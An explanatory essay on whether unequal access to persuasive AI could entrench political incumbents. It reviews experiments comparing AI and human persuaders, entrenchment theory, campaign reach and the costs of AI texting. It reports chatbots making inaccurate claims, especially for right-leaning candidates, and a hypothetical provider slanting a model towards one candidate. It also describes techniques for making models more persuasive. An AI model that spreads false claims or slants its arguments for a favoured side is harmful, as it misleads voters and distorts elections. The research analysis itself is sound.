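# Preventing unequal access to persuasive AI from entrenching incumbents

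## What unequal access to persuasive AI means

Persuasive AI is AI used to change what people believe, whom they vote for or whether they act, usually through conversation or tailored messages. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report a series of experiments in which such systems changed opinions in text conversations more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. They warn that contests now decided by human motivation, reasoning and rhetorical skill could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI. In elections, incumbents may become harder to unseat if they get better use of persuasive AI than their challengers.

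In an imaginary race for a seat in the US House of Representatives, the incumbent (the person or party now holding the office up for election) has served three terms, and the challenger is a school principal running for the first time. Both plan to hold text conversations about housing costs with the same 40,000 undecided voters and to have an AI system write the messages.

Suppose the incumbent's party has a contract for one of the most capable models, while the challenger uses a free one. The incumbent then has the more persuasive AI in every conversation. Or suppose both rent the same model, but the incumbent's campaign has spent six years collecting phone numbers and notes on what each household cares about, while the challenger has bought a list on which a third of the numbers no longer work. Their arguments are equally good, but the incumbent's reach more people. Or suppose the models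 and lists are the same, but the company that built the model has trained it to argue fluently for the incumbent's housing plan and to hedge when users ask it to argue for the challenger's.

That company is a provider, meaning it builds an AI model and decides who may use it and for what. Each version of the race contains an access asymmetry, a difference between rivals in the models, terms, data or channels they can use to persuade. Entrenchment is a stronger charge, because it means using present power to make oneself harder to remove at later elections. An access asymmetry need not involve entrenchment, since a challenger backed by a billionaire could easily have the better model.

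### Two routes to concentrated influence

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways AI that outperforms human experts could concentrate influence among already powerful actors. We can call them the deployer route and the supplier route.

On the deployer route, power goes to whoever can most easily get and use the best systems. Those users could be large corporations, political campaigns and nation states, which already spend heavily to influence public opinion, often with modest effects per message. AI could make that spending more effective. Because AI out-persuaded experts as well as ordinary people, these actors could use it to replace the professional persuaders in their text campaigns, whereas a weaker system could only have assisted them.

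In the supplier route, the companies that build and control the models hold the leverage, even when everyone in a contest has equal access to the best systems. These companies can decide, for example, which positions a model will argue for.

So a guarantee that every candidate gets the same model on the same terms would narrow the deployer route but leave the supplier route open. It might even widen the supplier route, because a slant in one model matters more when more campaigns depend on the same few models.

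The deployer route favours whoever has the money and the skill, and the supplier route favours whoever the provider prefers. To show that either route entrenches incumbents, one would also have to show that officeholders tend to be better equipped than their challengers, or that providers have some reason to please them.

Hackenburg and colleagues also give the case for the opposite result. If anyone could afford expert-level persuasion, local campaigners and small charities would have a better chance against richer, long-established rivals. The school principal, who could never have hired a team of expert canvassers, can now rent an AI that is more persuasive than they are. Voters might also benefit, because the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives in a conversation. That benefit depends on whether the information is accurate, which varied widely between models,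 and on what voters would otherwise have read or heard.

The argument looks strong when the challenger lacks skilled persuaders, but it is weaker when she lacks an audience, because a cheap model does not come with working phone numbers or another way to reach people. The same authors point out that platforms and messaging systems control who can contact whom, and that digital messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

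### When an advantage becomes unfair

One side is better equipped in nearly every election, so inequality alone can't be the objection. In *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), the political scientists Levitsky and Way distinguish normal advantages from disqualifying ones. They studied 35 regimes of the 1990s in which opposition parties competed seriously for power, and sometimes won, despite the large disadvantage created by incumbents' abuse of the state. They concede that incumbents have some advantage in all democracies, including privileged access to media and finance, so they set the bar high. They call a playing field uneven only when three conditions hold together: incumbents widely abuse state institutions for partisan ends, the system favours incumbents at the opposition's expense, and this seriously impairs the opposition's ability to organise and compete.

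They look for this in resources, media and the law. In Mexico's 1994 election, the count was technically clean, but the ruling party admitted to spending 13 times as much as the two main opposition parties combined. In Peru under Alberto Fujimori, private television stations took up to $1.5 million a month from the state intelligence service to limit their coverage of the opposition. In Croatia, independent newspapers had faced more than 230 government-sponsored libel suits by 1997.

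Levitsky and Way give two reasons for treating the playing field separately from free elections and civil liberties, and both apply to AI. First, skewed access to money and media has much of its effect between elections, when observers are not watching. Second, some of the worst arrangements violate nobody's civil liberties. Closing a newspaper plainly violates press freedom, but a government may not violate it if its friends happen to own all the newspapers. Similarly, an AI provider that quietly gave the ruling party better service might not violate anyone's civil liberties.

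None of the three versions of the House race comes near this threshold. A race would approach it if the government paid for the ruling party's AI, or used tax inspections and licences to punish providers that served the opposition. The second has a precedent in Ukraine, where, according to Levitsky and Way, the tax authorities routinely targeted businesses that financed opposition parties.

### How large the ordinary advantage is

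The ordinary incumbency advantage, the extra votes a candidate or party wins because it already holds the seat, is well below that bar. Myers, Silfa and colleagues (2025), in *Do Incumbents Still Enjoy a Financial Advantage?*, estimated it for US elections by comparing seats that Democrats barely won with seats they barely lost. If something close to chance decides such races, any gap between the two groups at the next election comes from holding the seat. Up to 2010, the gap was about 11 percentage points of the vote. After 2010, it fell to about 6 points across all the offices studied, and to about 4.5 in Congress.

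FairVote's *U.S. House results can be predicted with 98% accuracy* puts the advantage of House incumbents even lower, at 1.1 points in 2024, a record low, against about six through the 2000s. FairVote, which campaigns for proportional representation, uses a different method, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable, but both show a steep fall.

By FairVote's count, voters returned 372 of the 383 House incumbents who reached the 2024 general election, or 97%. The rate is this high, even though the incumbency advantage is small, because most of them sat in districts that would have elected almost anyone from their party. The average margin in House races was 27 points, and only 37 races ended with a margin below five. An AI edge worth even one point would be large compared with the ordinary incumbency advantage, but it would change the winner in few general elections. In safe seats,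 the main threat to an incumbent is a rival in the party's own primary, where party labels don't help voters choose.

Donors have changed too, though not all in the same direction. Myers and colleagues found that before 2010, narrowly winning a seat in Congress raised a party's share of individual donations in the next race there by about 14 percentage points. Afterwards, the effect was under 3 points. Among corporate political action committees, through which companies channel campaign money, the effect rose from about 49 points to about 65. The usual explanation is that companies pay for access to lawmakers. AI providers also have a good deal at stake in legislation, so the same motive could incline them towards incumbents. This is only a reason for suspicion, because donating to a campaign is different from setting the terms on which a company sells its model.

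### Persuading well and shutting rivals out

Levitsky and Way do not count the advantages of US congressional incumbents as a failure of democracy, partly because incumbents of both major parties have them. But if incumbents of both parties had better AI than their challengers, every seat could become harder for a challenger to win, even if the balance between the parties stayed the same.

In a 1998 article, "Politics as Markets", the legal scholars Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes developed a theory for this kind of case. They borrowed the idea of a lock-up from corporate law, where it means a deal that protects a favoured bidder for a company against rival bids. They argued that officeholders are tempted to lock up the political system in a similar way, because they like stability and they control many of the rules of elections. In their view, courts should look for barriers to entry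 in politics much as antitrust law does in business. The harm is the loss of competition itself, which makes those in power less answerable to voters, and the two big parties can inflict it together.

Schleicher (2004), in *“Politics as Markets” Reconsidered*, accepts the analogy between elections and markets but objects that US elections are a peculiar kind of market. When each district elects one member and the candidate with the most votes wins, politics tends towards two parties whatever the courts do, so attacking every barrier to a third party may achieve little. He adds that people value competition for several conflicting reasons, which support different rules. His objection is strongest for third parties. It is a much weaker reason to allow barriers against a major-party challenger or a rival in a primary, and Schleicher himself wants courts to keep primaries open.

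In *Majoritarianism and Minoritarianism in the Law of Democracy* (2024), Issacharoff and Pildes, who developed the theory, write that they once worried about majority parties and incumbents entrenching themselves, and now worry as much about minority factions that capture a party from within. Cheap persuasive AI that helps outsiders defeat incumbents in primaries might reduce incumbent entrenchment but make it easier for such factions to capture a party.

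Even a strong believer in competition does not have to object when one side keeps winning. Pildes (2006), in *The Constitution and Political Competition*, writes that a permanent political minority is owed only "a fair chance to persuade the political majority" and equal treatment under law. What he attacks is the officeholders' power to choose their own voters by drawing district lines. In 2002 the winner got less than 60% of the vote in 31% of the House districts that commissions had drawn, against about 16% of those drawn by state legislatures. (He acknowledges other causes of safe seats, among them more consistent party-line voting.)

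In the House race, an incumbent who raises money from willing donors, rents the best model and wins the argument has persuaded well, and the challenger's complaint is about unequal resources. An incumbent who uses the powers of office to deny the challenger a comparable model or block her messages to voters has taken away the challenger's fair chance to persuade. Only the second incumbent is entrenching herself, though the first may be just as hard to beat.

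In practice, entrenchment is hard to separate from normal politics. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, distinguish formal entrenchment, which changes the rules of elections or lawmaking, from functional entrenchment, which works through ordinary policies that happen to strengthen allies or weaken opponents. Their leading example is a 2011 Wisconsin labour law that curtailed public-sector unions, which mostly supported Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. They doubt that anyone can draw a clean boundary between such measures and normal politics, and they end by questioning how useful the concept of entrenchment is.

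Their doubt is fair, and AI policy will produce plenty of hard cases. For example, a law that requires an expensive safety audit of any AI system that talks to voters might protect them from deception. An incumbent with a full campaign account could easily afford the audit, but it might price out the school principal, and the legislators who voted for the law would know that. Motive is hard to prove in a case like this, but it is easier to check whether a challenger can still get a comparable model on comparable terms and reach voters with it.

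Contribution law, spending caps and a duty to serve rival campaigns on equal terms apply to the deployer route, while disclosure rules and scrutiny of providers' own usage policies apply to the supplier route. Where officeholders themselves shut rivals out, the remedy has to limit how they use public money, government data and their power over providers.

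## How strongly AI persuades voters, and for how long

Better AI helps an incumbent only if it wins more votes than whatever the challenger has, which could be a cheaper model, a team of volunteers or nothing. Researchers can now estimate fairly precisely how much a conversation with an AI changes people's opinions on a policy. They know less about how much it changes their votes, and very little about its effect when a campaign uses it on voters who haven't signed up for a study.

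### AI against human experts

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting the data. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

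People's answers can drift between two surveys even when nobody tries to persuade them. The researchers therefore had a control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic and measured every effect against that group. An effect of 10 points means that people ended up 10 points higher on the scale than they would have after a non-political chat, not that 10% of them changed sides.

The human persuaders were skilled and had good reasons to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize and a bonus for each conversation. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

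| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans. The team then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' effect rose by one point, which could easily be chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

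An incumbent's advantage from using AI depends on how the challenger reaches voters. If the challenger has skilled canvassers texting the same voters, the advantage is five or six points per conversation. If the challenger has nobody to text them, it is the full 13 points. If both sides use AI, the advantage comes only from the difference between their models.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. A donation is better evidence than a survey answer, although giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than abandoning one's party.

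### Why the AI won

The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters.

The researchers think the extra words helped because they contained more checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the slowed-down AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is only a correlation, and the slowdown changed length, pace and number of claims together, so the evidence that claims in particular matter is weaker than the evidence that speed and length together do. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. When the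 AI slowed down, participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell most, and their ratings of whether they felt understood fell only about half as much.

Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. A campaign that lets its AI invent facts would therefore lose little persuasive effect in the conversation itself, though it might be harmed later if a journalist or the other side obtained the transcript.

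If the advantage comes from the volume of relevant claims, it will be hard for one side to monopolize, because any capable model can produce many such claims at almost no cost. Model size and post-training (further training that shapes a model for a purpose, such as persuasion) also affect how persuasive a model is.

### Why votes move less than opinions

In the imaginary House race, a voter might accept everything the AI says about housing costs and still vote for the party they have always voted for. Voters have often barely thought about a particular housing plan, so a few new facts can strongly affect their opinion of it. Their vote depends on dozens of issues, their judgement of the two candidates and, for most Americans, a long-standing party loyalty.

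Lin and colleagues published the main experiment on votes in *Nature* in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Participants rated their preference between the two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which raised support for the AI's candidate by two or three points on average.

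The AI had more effect on people who initially opposed the candidate it promoted. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), an account from Cornell University, reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. (Gabriela Czarnek, a co-author, puts the second figure at 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.) Both accounts put the effect at roughly four times that of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, one of the senior authors, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect".

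The effect was much larger in Canada and Poland, where the AI moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The researchers tested 1,530 Canadians in the week before the April 2025 federal election and 2,118 Poles in the two weeks before the May 2025 presidential election. Here too, the effect shrank when the researchers stopped the AI from citing facts and data, by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Most of the AI's claims were accurate, but in all three countries it made more inaccurate claims when it argued for right-leaning candidates.

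The best evidence that voters' views on issues are easier to change than their views on candidates comes from the same team's test in Massachusetts, where voters were about to decide whether to legalise psychedelic drugs. The shift in opinion reached double digits, compared with two or three points for the presidential candidates. Ballot measures carry no party label, and few people had spent years arguing about this one.

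The Canadian and Polish results complicate this, because candidate preferences there moved almost as far as opinions on issues. Perhaps Americans had already heard so much about Trump that another conversation could add little. This is only a guess, but if it is right, voters in the American presidential race are unusually hard to persuade, and results in a less familiar contest could be closer to those in Canada and Poland.

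Moving along the scale also doesn't always change a person's vote. A likely Trump voter who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale where 100 means complete support for Harris still votes for Trump. A shift of that size changes votes only among people near the middle, so the AI's effect on an election depends on how many of them there are.

Ordinary campaigning persuades so few voters in general elections that AI could outperform it with only a small effect. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 earlier field experiments, in which campaigns contacted some voters and left comparable ones alone, and added nine new ones. In both sets, the average effect on whom people voted for was zero. These experiments predate chatbots, so they are not direct evidence about AI. But they suggest caution about effects found in experiments where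 researchers pay people for their attention. Advertisements also shift opinion a little in surveys, but the effect tends to shrink or disappear in a real campaign.

It is unclear how much AI's persuasive effect shrinks outside a survey. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a persuasive video's effect in a survey would remain if the video ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers could not skip. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%. If the effect of conversations with an AI shrank as much as the median expert expected for videos, a 3.9-point shift would become about half a point. It might shrink less, because a person typing replies is paying attention.

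Some voters were persuaded even though the average effect was zero. In a summary for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America, a canvassing group, ran early experiments to find which voters it could persuade. In one state, targeting those voters produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls, past experience and intuition.

Their estimate of zero effect also applies to general elections, where most voters follow their party. A primary is more like the Massachusetts ballot, so the primaries that threaten incumbents in safe seats are a likely place for AI persuasion to change results, if it changes them anywhere.

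### How quickly the effect fades

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants back, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies again, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. This reduced the AI's lead to 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The team had not preregistered this follow-up, so it is slightly weaker evidence than the main results.

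Other studies measured effects over the first few weeks. Chen and colleagues had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argue that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Support rose immediately by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained after five weeks. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, and surveyed them again three weeks later.

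| Study | Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Chen and colleagues | Immigration (average of three questions) | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Lin and colleagues, reported by Vargiu and Nai | US presidential candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British policies | 10 months (median) | 14% |

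These studies used different models, subjects and questions, so the rows don't show a single effect fading over time. Still, much of the effect seems to disappear within weeks, while a small part lasts for most of a year.

For a campaign, this makes a late conversation worth much more than an early one. Suppose the school principal can afford one conversation with each undecided voter before a November election. If she holds them in January, a 13-point shift on her housing plan might be down to about two points when people vote. If she waits until late October, she keeps most of it. (Where people vote early or by post, "late" means just before the ballots arrive.)

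An incumbent can begin persuading voters years before a challenger decides to run, but most of that persuasion will have worn off by the election. The early start is more useful for collecting phone numbers and learning who might be open to persuasion. It would help more with persuasion itself if a campaign could maintain the effect by talking to the same voters every month. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

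In the field experiments that Kalla and Broockman collected, as Mother Jones summarised them, advertising a few months before an election looked promising, but the effect wore off by election day because party loyalty was so strong. Human campaigners could therefore reach voters early and see the effect fade, or wait until most voters had made up their minds. The Canadian and Polish results suggest that AI might still shift people's views in the last two weeks. But the researchers measured those shifts right after a conversation they had arranged, so we don't know how many lasted even until election day.

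### What happens in a real campaign

Nearly all of this evidence comes from conversations that researchers paid people to have. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would never opt into such a study may respond differently, and that it is hard to get people to keep texting for 14 minutes outside one. The persuaders in their study were also strangers to the participants, so a message from a friend or a trusted local figure might still be more persuasive than the AI.

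Velez and colleagues show that AI's persuasive effect depends heavily on whether a conversation about the issue takes place. In their main experiment, one openly persuasive conversation moved support for a universal basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly added arguments when the subject came up moved it by about one point.

Campaigns can be open about their aims, but they still have to get people to reply. Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to their chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

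The same paper estimates that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per vote, against $100 for traditional methods. This comparison is biased towards AI because the team assumed that a video would keep only 1% of its survey effect in the real world, the lowest guess from any of their experts, but that the chatbot would keep all of its own. With the median guess of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per vote. The paper discloses both assumptions, and newer models are more persuasive than the ones tested, but these figures are poor evidence that AI is already cheaper.

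By the 2026 midterms, campaigns were using AI to converse with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports on Ace Parsi, a Democrat challenging a Republican congressman in West Virginia, who describes himself as "pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms*, a partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, says 5% to 10% of people respond and 10% to 20% of respondents exchange ten or more texts. If he is right, between 0.5% and 2% of the people a campaign texts have conversations even roughly like those in the experiments.

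Those conversations may also be less persuasive. Convos, another AI texting company, tells campaigns to have their bots write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. That is a sensible way to get a reply, but it rules out the long, claim-filled messages that seem to have made AI more persuasive than expert humans. A bot that writes short texts may perform more like the slowed-down AI, which only matched the debaters. Even so, a challenger who could text thousands of voters as persuasively as a champion debater would be much better off than she is now.

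The best-documented case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied. Taylor won easily, but we can't tell whether the texts helped because there was no comparison group. Even on the generous assumption that every reply led to a full conversation, and that each conversation made a vote for Taylor 10 percentage points more likely, the texts would have added only about 1,000 votes. At the same rates, the incumbent in the imaginary House race would gain about 36 votes from 40,000 undecided voters, compared with 4,000 if all of them had the conversation.

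A randomised trial would replace these guesses with a measurement. A campaign would have an AI text or call a random part of its list, then compare those voters with the rest. No such trial of AI persuasion in a real race appears to have been published by early December 2026. There is good evidence on how ordinary texts affect turnout. Northeastern University (2026) reports a study of the 2018 midterms in which text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people.

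The closest studies of AI canvassing measure attitudes. Several of them adapt deep canvassing, in which a canvasser has a long, personal conversation with a voter and encourages them to see an issue from someone else's perspective. *Deep canvassing using AI* assigned 1,111 American adults to such a conversation about immigration or to a neutral chat. Support for pro-immigration policies rose by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect well below the 0.36 that Velez and colleagues found for one conversation about basic income. In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot on social media could reduce prejudice towards transgender people, using in-person canvassing as the benchmark.

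Another gap is that Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text. On the phone or at the door, the AI could not deliver 294 words in a second, and a human canvasser's warmth or local standing might count for more. *The Sound of Persuasion* put 4,300 people in phone conversations with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their political views, but it was designed to compare male and female voices, not AI and human callers.

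Campaigns and their suppliers may learn how strongly AI persuades voters, and for how long, before the public does. The Vector Political partner told NPR that clients are reluctant to go public, partly because they don't want to share their "secret sauce". Working America's experience suggests that such private knowledge could be valuable, since a campaign that has tested which voters respond to AI, and when, could have an advantage over a rival with the same model and no test results.

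## Whether the model, the data or the reach decides who gains

An incumbent could have a more persuasive model than a challenger, know more about voters, or be able to get more of them into a conversation. People usually worry about the model. A challenger can copy some of these advantages in a week and others hardly at all, so it is useful to know how much each one helps the incumbent.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

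Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) separately measured several possible sources of persuasiveness in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from very small ones to the largest commercial systems of the time, and the researchers varied the models' training and instructions.

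| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| New post-training by the developer, same model (GPT-4o) | 3.5 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Model size mattered less than one might expect. The researchers' curve predicts that a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the largest ones would gain only 3.2 points. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the bigger ones weren't reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, ahead of GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), which are probably much larger.

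The prompt is the easiest of these advantages to copy, because anyone can type the same instruction. Telling the AI to focus on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Prompts based on deep canvassing, or on framing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than a prompt telling the AI to be as persuasive as it could.

When the team told a large model to make up information, it didn't become detectably more persuasive either, although it made more false claims.

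These results give less reason to fear that whoever has the biggest model will win the argument. Private post-training is still a concern, because the largest gain in the table came from OpenAI's own post-training, which outsiders can't inspect. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that powerful actors with privileged access to such techniques could gain a substantial advantage. A provider could give a favoured campaign that advantage without building a larger model.

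### How far an open-weight model can catch up

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the provider's permission, so a challenger could use one even if every provider refused to serve her. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making such models more persuasive. They first trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, but this made no detectable difference.

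The second way used a reward model, a separate model that predicted, from the conversation so far, how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the main model wrote at least 12 replies and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, which at least matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

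That is encouraging for challengers, but the method still depended on a provider, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained through OpenAI's service. The training also used 56,283 conversations for which researchers had measured how far each person's opinion moved. By March 2025, GPT-4o was again more persuasive than the small model.

A challenger would struggle to find a similar set of conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld nearly all the transcripts from their 2026 experiments with human experts, partly because people could use them to train persuasion models. AI texting firms can collect their own. Vector Political had held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations by July 2026, according to *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). That is about half as many as the reward model needed, though voters don't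 normally rate their opinions before and after texting with a campaign. A firm that worked for only one party could use such data to give all that party's candidates an advantage, incumbents and challengers alike.

Newer work shows that the choice of model still matters. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people. The second, in November 2025, compared four frontier models in conversations about immigration and the minimum wage. Half the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and half used the facts-and-evidence prompt from the *Science* paper. The table gives the change in the share of people who took the AI's side, so its figures aren't comparable with the 0–100 ratings above.

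| Model | Plain prompt (points) | Facts-and-evidence prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Averaged over both prompts, Claude led with 18.7 points and Grok came last with 11.8. But GPT-5 scored more than nine points lower with its worse prompt than with its better one, a larger difference than the gap between Claude and Grok. With the better prompt for each, Claude and GPT-5 were level. The margins of error are wide, so the exact figures should be given little weight. Still, a campaign that tested its prompts on a second-choice model could easily beat one that rented the best model without testing its prompts.

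Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their chatbots were more persuasive than a campaign advertisement on immigration (20.3 points versus 13.5), whereas in 2025 they had found chatbots and advertisements about equal. Better models probably explain some of the change, but the instructions also changed. The 2025 chatbots followed advice from canvassers' training materials, a style that did badly in the *Science* experiments. They also typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation, while the newer ones wrote more than 600.

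Neither the 2026 comparison of models nor the 2026 contest with human experts included an open-weight model, so neither shows how far a challenger who had to rely on one would fall behind today.

### What data about voters adds

Campaigns can use data about voters to tailor what the AI says to each person (personalisation) or to choose whom to contact (targeting). Personalisation gets more attention, but it added only 0.4 points in the *Science* experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving the AI each person's opinion and reasons for it, training it on conversations labelled with personal details, and using those details to choose replies. No method added more than one point.

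The participants supplied this information themselves, so it was probably more accurate than a campaign's guesses. A conversation also reduces the need for a file on each voter, because people tell the AI what they care about.

Other research is more mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites one study in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about the other person, but also large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) had explicitly tested personalisation. The *Science* result is therefore the strongest evidence available, but it covers British adults discussing policies, not voters choosing between candidates.

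Targeting could be worth more, as Working America's early tests suggest. AI may also be more useful with some voters than others. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people fairly opposed to a policy, but 3.7 among those who already leaned towards it. (People who already agree have less room to move, which may explain part of this.)

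In the imaginary House race, the incumbent's six years of notes would therefore do little to improve the AI's wording. The notes would help her campaign decide whom to text, and the working phone numbers would let it reach those people.

### Counting the votes

A simple formula puts the model and the audience together:

votes won over = voters × reach × effect

Reach is the share of voters who have the conversation, and effect is how much the conversation raises their chance of voting for the candidate.

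Suppose the district has 300,000 voters and each campaign talks to 10% of them. The incumbent's model has an effect of 2.0 percentage points and the school principal's has an effect of 1.5. The incumbent wins over 600 votes and the principal 450, a gap of 150. Now suppose both use the stronger model, but the principal reaches only 2% of voters. She wins over 120 votes and the gap grows to 480.

| | Incumbent's reach and effect | Challenger's reach and effect | Gap in votes |
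|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | 10%, 2.0 points | 10%, 1.5 points | 150 |
| Better reach | 10%, 2.0 points | 2%, 2.0 points | 480 |

An effect of two points is about as large as the shift in ratings that chatbots produced between Harris and Trump. The formula ignores voters who talk to both campaigns. Even the larger gap is 0.16% of the district, so either advantage would decide only a very close race.

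In the formula, a model five times as persuasive would be worth as much as an audience five times as large, but reach varies more in practice. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that popular online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones.

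Two campaigns in the same district could plausibly differ in reach by a factor of five, though a factor of a hundred is unlikely. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the strongest model's average effect was only about 1.6 times the weakest's. In the example, the principal could make up for her weaker model by reaching 13.3% of voters instead of 10%. If she reached only 2%, she would need a model five times as persuasive as the incumbent's to catch up.

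Reach also limits how many votes a better model can gain. Vector Political's partner told Javaid that the firm's 20,000 to 30,000 conversations came from 2.5 million texts, or roughly one conversation per hundred texts. If both campaigns in the example reached only 1% of voters, the incumbent's better model would gain her 15 votes.

Equal access to better AI could widen the gap. If both campaigns switched to a model with a four-point effect while the incumbent still reached 10% of voters and the principal 2%, each would gain twice as many votes as before, and the gap would double from 480 to 960 votes.

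Even people who regularly use a provider's chatbot may never raise the subject it wants to persuade them about. Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week with their chatbot, and chose basic income as the topic partly because it comes up easily in talk about jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to the persuasive version had heard it mention the policy. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end of eight weeks, 40% still hadn't heard the chatbot mention it. A House candidate would presumably come up much less often than basic income.

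### What a persuaded voter costs

Money can buy reach, up to a point. The 2025 estimate by Chen and colleagues of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter includes a useful breakdown of the costs, though it is a poor guide to whether chatbots are cheaper than advertising.

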